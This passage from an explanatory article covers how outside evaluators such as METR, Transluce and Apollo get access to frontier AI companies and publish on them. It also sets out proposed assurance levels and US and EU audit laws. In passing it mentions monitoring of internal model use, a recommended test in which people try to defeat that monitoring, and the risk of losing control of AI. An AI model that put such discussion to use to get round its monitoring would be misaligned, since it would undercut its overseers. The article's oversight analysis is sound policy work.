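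Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its models. It reasons that evaluators also work with its rivals, and that design details seldom matter to a risk assessment but would do a lot of damage if they leaked. Staff can still share design details with explicit approval. METR has to keep its embedded team separate from colleagues who do other work, including other projects with Anthropic.

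OpenAI's terms allow much less than the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees. None of the four can read the staff's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

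OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Access to staff is still important, because an employee might have mentioned in casual conversation the contractor platforms that Anthropic's February risk report missed.

### Who may block or edit the report

Under the standard contract terms OpenAI published in 2025, an outside assessor had to submit its work for written approval before publishing. Anything the assessor learned from an unreleased model, including the model's answers to the assessor's own questions, counted as OpenAI's confidential information.

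OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and it changed no conclusions because of their review. However, OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

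Anthropic now sorts its evaluators into three levels. At the lowest level, Anthropic decides what evaluators see and must approve what they publish. Evaluators at the second level see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can have them remove information in set categories. They may say publicly whether they think a removal was justified. METR, the only evaluator at the top level, has the same publication rights and employee-like access. Even for METR, Anthropic makes the final decision on whether a passage falls into one of the categories.

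The practice has been more restrictive than the announcement. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's November assessment of its research speed, perhaps because the parties had agreed on the work earlier. Anthropic said it made its many removals to keep out details that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where information is missing but not what it was.

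OpenAI places an unusual restriction on what Apollo can publish from conversations with OpenAI staff. According to Apollo's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from employees' mistaken remarks, but it also lets the company block publication of accurate remarks that Apollo cannot establish independently.

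### How much should evaluators publish?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies privately sought significant control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors, and the precautions under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work.

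The companies' concerns have merit. A description of how one company trains its models faster could help other companies, including careless ones, do the same. Details of a flaw in a bioweapon filter would help attackers until someone fixes it. METR itself considers it very reasonable for developers to check reports for sensitive material.

Employees may also say less to someone who can quote them, and a company may write a blander risk report if it expects outsiders to publish the contents. Anthropic's August report offers some evidence that companies are more open in private. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the public version that AI sped up research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely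 too high than too low.

But this example also supports publication. The public knows about the difference only because an evaluator read both versions and could write about them. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A company that expects someone to compare its public and private versions has a reason to make them more alike. It could do so by being more open in public or more guarded in private, and we can't tell from one case which is more likely.

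In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes a more basic argument for openness. The science of predicting whether people will lose control of AI is young and has no settled method for measuring the danger. Cotra therefore worries about relying on evaluators to "verify" safety claims, because companies do not yet make claims precise enough to check. Other researchers need the evidence itself to develop standards. An accountant can give a one-line opinion on a company's books because accountants broadly agree on how to read them, but AI evaluators do not yet have such agreement.

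METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. When experts disagree about what evidence means, a summary of one team's opinion is a poor substitute for the evidence itself.

The two sides could agree on more than they have so far. Evaluators can keep a flaw in a filter secret until the company fixes it, as in coordinated disclosure, and then publish it, because by then it is mostly useless to attackers. Trade secrets are harder to handle this way, since a training method may stay valuable for years. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial secrets can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk. Evidence about how fast AI is improving AI research is one example.

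### Must the company answer, and does anyone test again?

The terms Transluce and Anthropic have described cover access and publication. They include no duty to act on what an evaluator finds, and no deadline comparable to the 90 days Google's Project Zero gives software vendors to fix a flaw.

Under OpenAI's arrangement, Transluce will give its unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can also take disputes over access or removals to the committee. The committee might order changes that no outsider could, but it is part of the organization being evaluated, and the public may never learn whether it ordered any.

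Evaluators can put some pressure on vendors by listing what they want. In its October review, METR recommended that Anthropic publish four pieces of information it had removed and run an end-to-end test in which people try to defeat its monitoring. Anyone can later check whether Anthropic followed these recommendations, much as METR's list for gpt-oss made OpenAI's changes easy to trace.

Frontier evaluations are more likely to be repeated than most commercial audits. SecureBio reviewed the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February report and is now reviewing the same chapter in the August edition. METR has reviewed the section on automated research in both editions. In its first review, METR (2026) promised a further update if the revised public version changed its opinion. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, though they have not settled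 the details.

Unlike the other evaluations, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered four rivals in one exercise. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR designed the exercise to be repeatable. If the same companies take part each time, this could become the nearest equivalent to the Gender Shades re-audit. But the companies can withdraw, as several did from the transparency index, and each had to approve the release of its own non-public information.

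Because models change quickly, Brundage and colleagues suggest attaching conditions to every finding, such as the version tested and the safeguards in place, and withdrawing the finding when any of them no longer holds. That would stop a company from citing a favorable result about a model it has since replaced.

### Four levels of assurance

These differences between contracts are hard for outsiders to follow, and two evaluations can both be called independent yet support very different conclusions. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify.

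At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described this level as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI. At AAL-2, the auditor needs more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and examines risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon.

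At AAL-3 the auditor relies on even fewer of the company's assumptions, and at AAL-4 it can rule out deception by the company about anything important. Neither level is feasible yet, for both technical and organizational reasons.

Suppose a company claims that it monitors every internal use of its models. At the first level, an auditor might test the monitoring on examples the company supplies. At the second, an auditor could interview staff and compare the monitoring records with a list of internal projects, which might reveal a project that nobody had connected to the monitoring system. Only an auditor at the top level could be confident that the company had not kept a project off the list.

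METR's position inside Anthropic appears close to the second level, on paper. Transluce's pilot is nearer the first, because OpenAI selects the tests Transluce can review and decides on each request for more access. Even AAL-2 would be a large improvement for readers, who now have to work out from the details of each report how much the evaluator accepted without checking. But the levels grade only the evidence behind an audit's conclusions, so a company could undergo a very thorough audit and still fix none of its faults.

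### What the law requires

The leading US companies, including Anthropic, have also jointly pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Whitford (2026) reported in *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable* that, by August 2026, state and federal lawmakers were proposing to go further and use third-party auditors to assess the risks of advanced models.

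California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. The report must summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved, though the company may lawfully report that they were not involved at all. Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from these documents, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. This disclosure requirement is close to the right METR negotiated for itself.

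SB 53 does not require a company to act on an evaluator's findings, but it allows penalties if the company breaks its own published framework. A promise in that framework to delay a release if outside tests reveal a certain danger therefore has some legal force, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep such promises vague.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines for a first violation reach $1 million, which is small for companies of that size. Like California's law, it deals mainly with what companies disclose about themselves.

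Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. SB 315, signed in July 2026, makes them annual from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Developers will then no longer be able to avoid scrutiny by not inviting auditors. But requiring audits does not necessarily force companies to act on them. New York City's law on hiring tools also requires yearly audits, yet it lets employers keep using a tool after a bad result. The effect of the Illinois law will depend largely on how much of each audit the public can read and whether anyone penalizes developers that leave reported faults unfixed.

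The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to combining outside evaluation with an authority that can require fixes. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to having independent outsiders evaluate the riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. They send the results to the EU's AI Office but need to publish only summaries, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks.

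The code does not oblige a company to accept an evaluator's recommendations, but the AI Act itself lets the European Commission run its own evaluations, require a company to reduce a serious risk, and restrict a model or take it off the market. An evaluator whose report reaches the Commission, even unpublished, could therefore have far more influence than one whose report reaches only the press.
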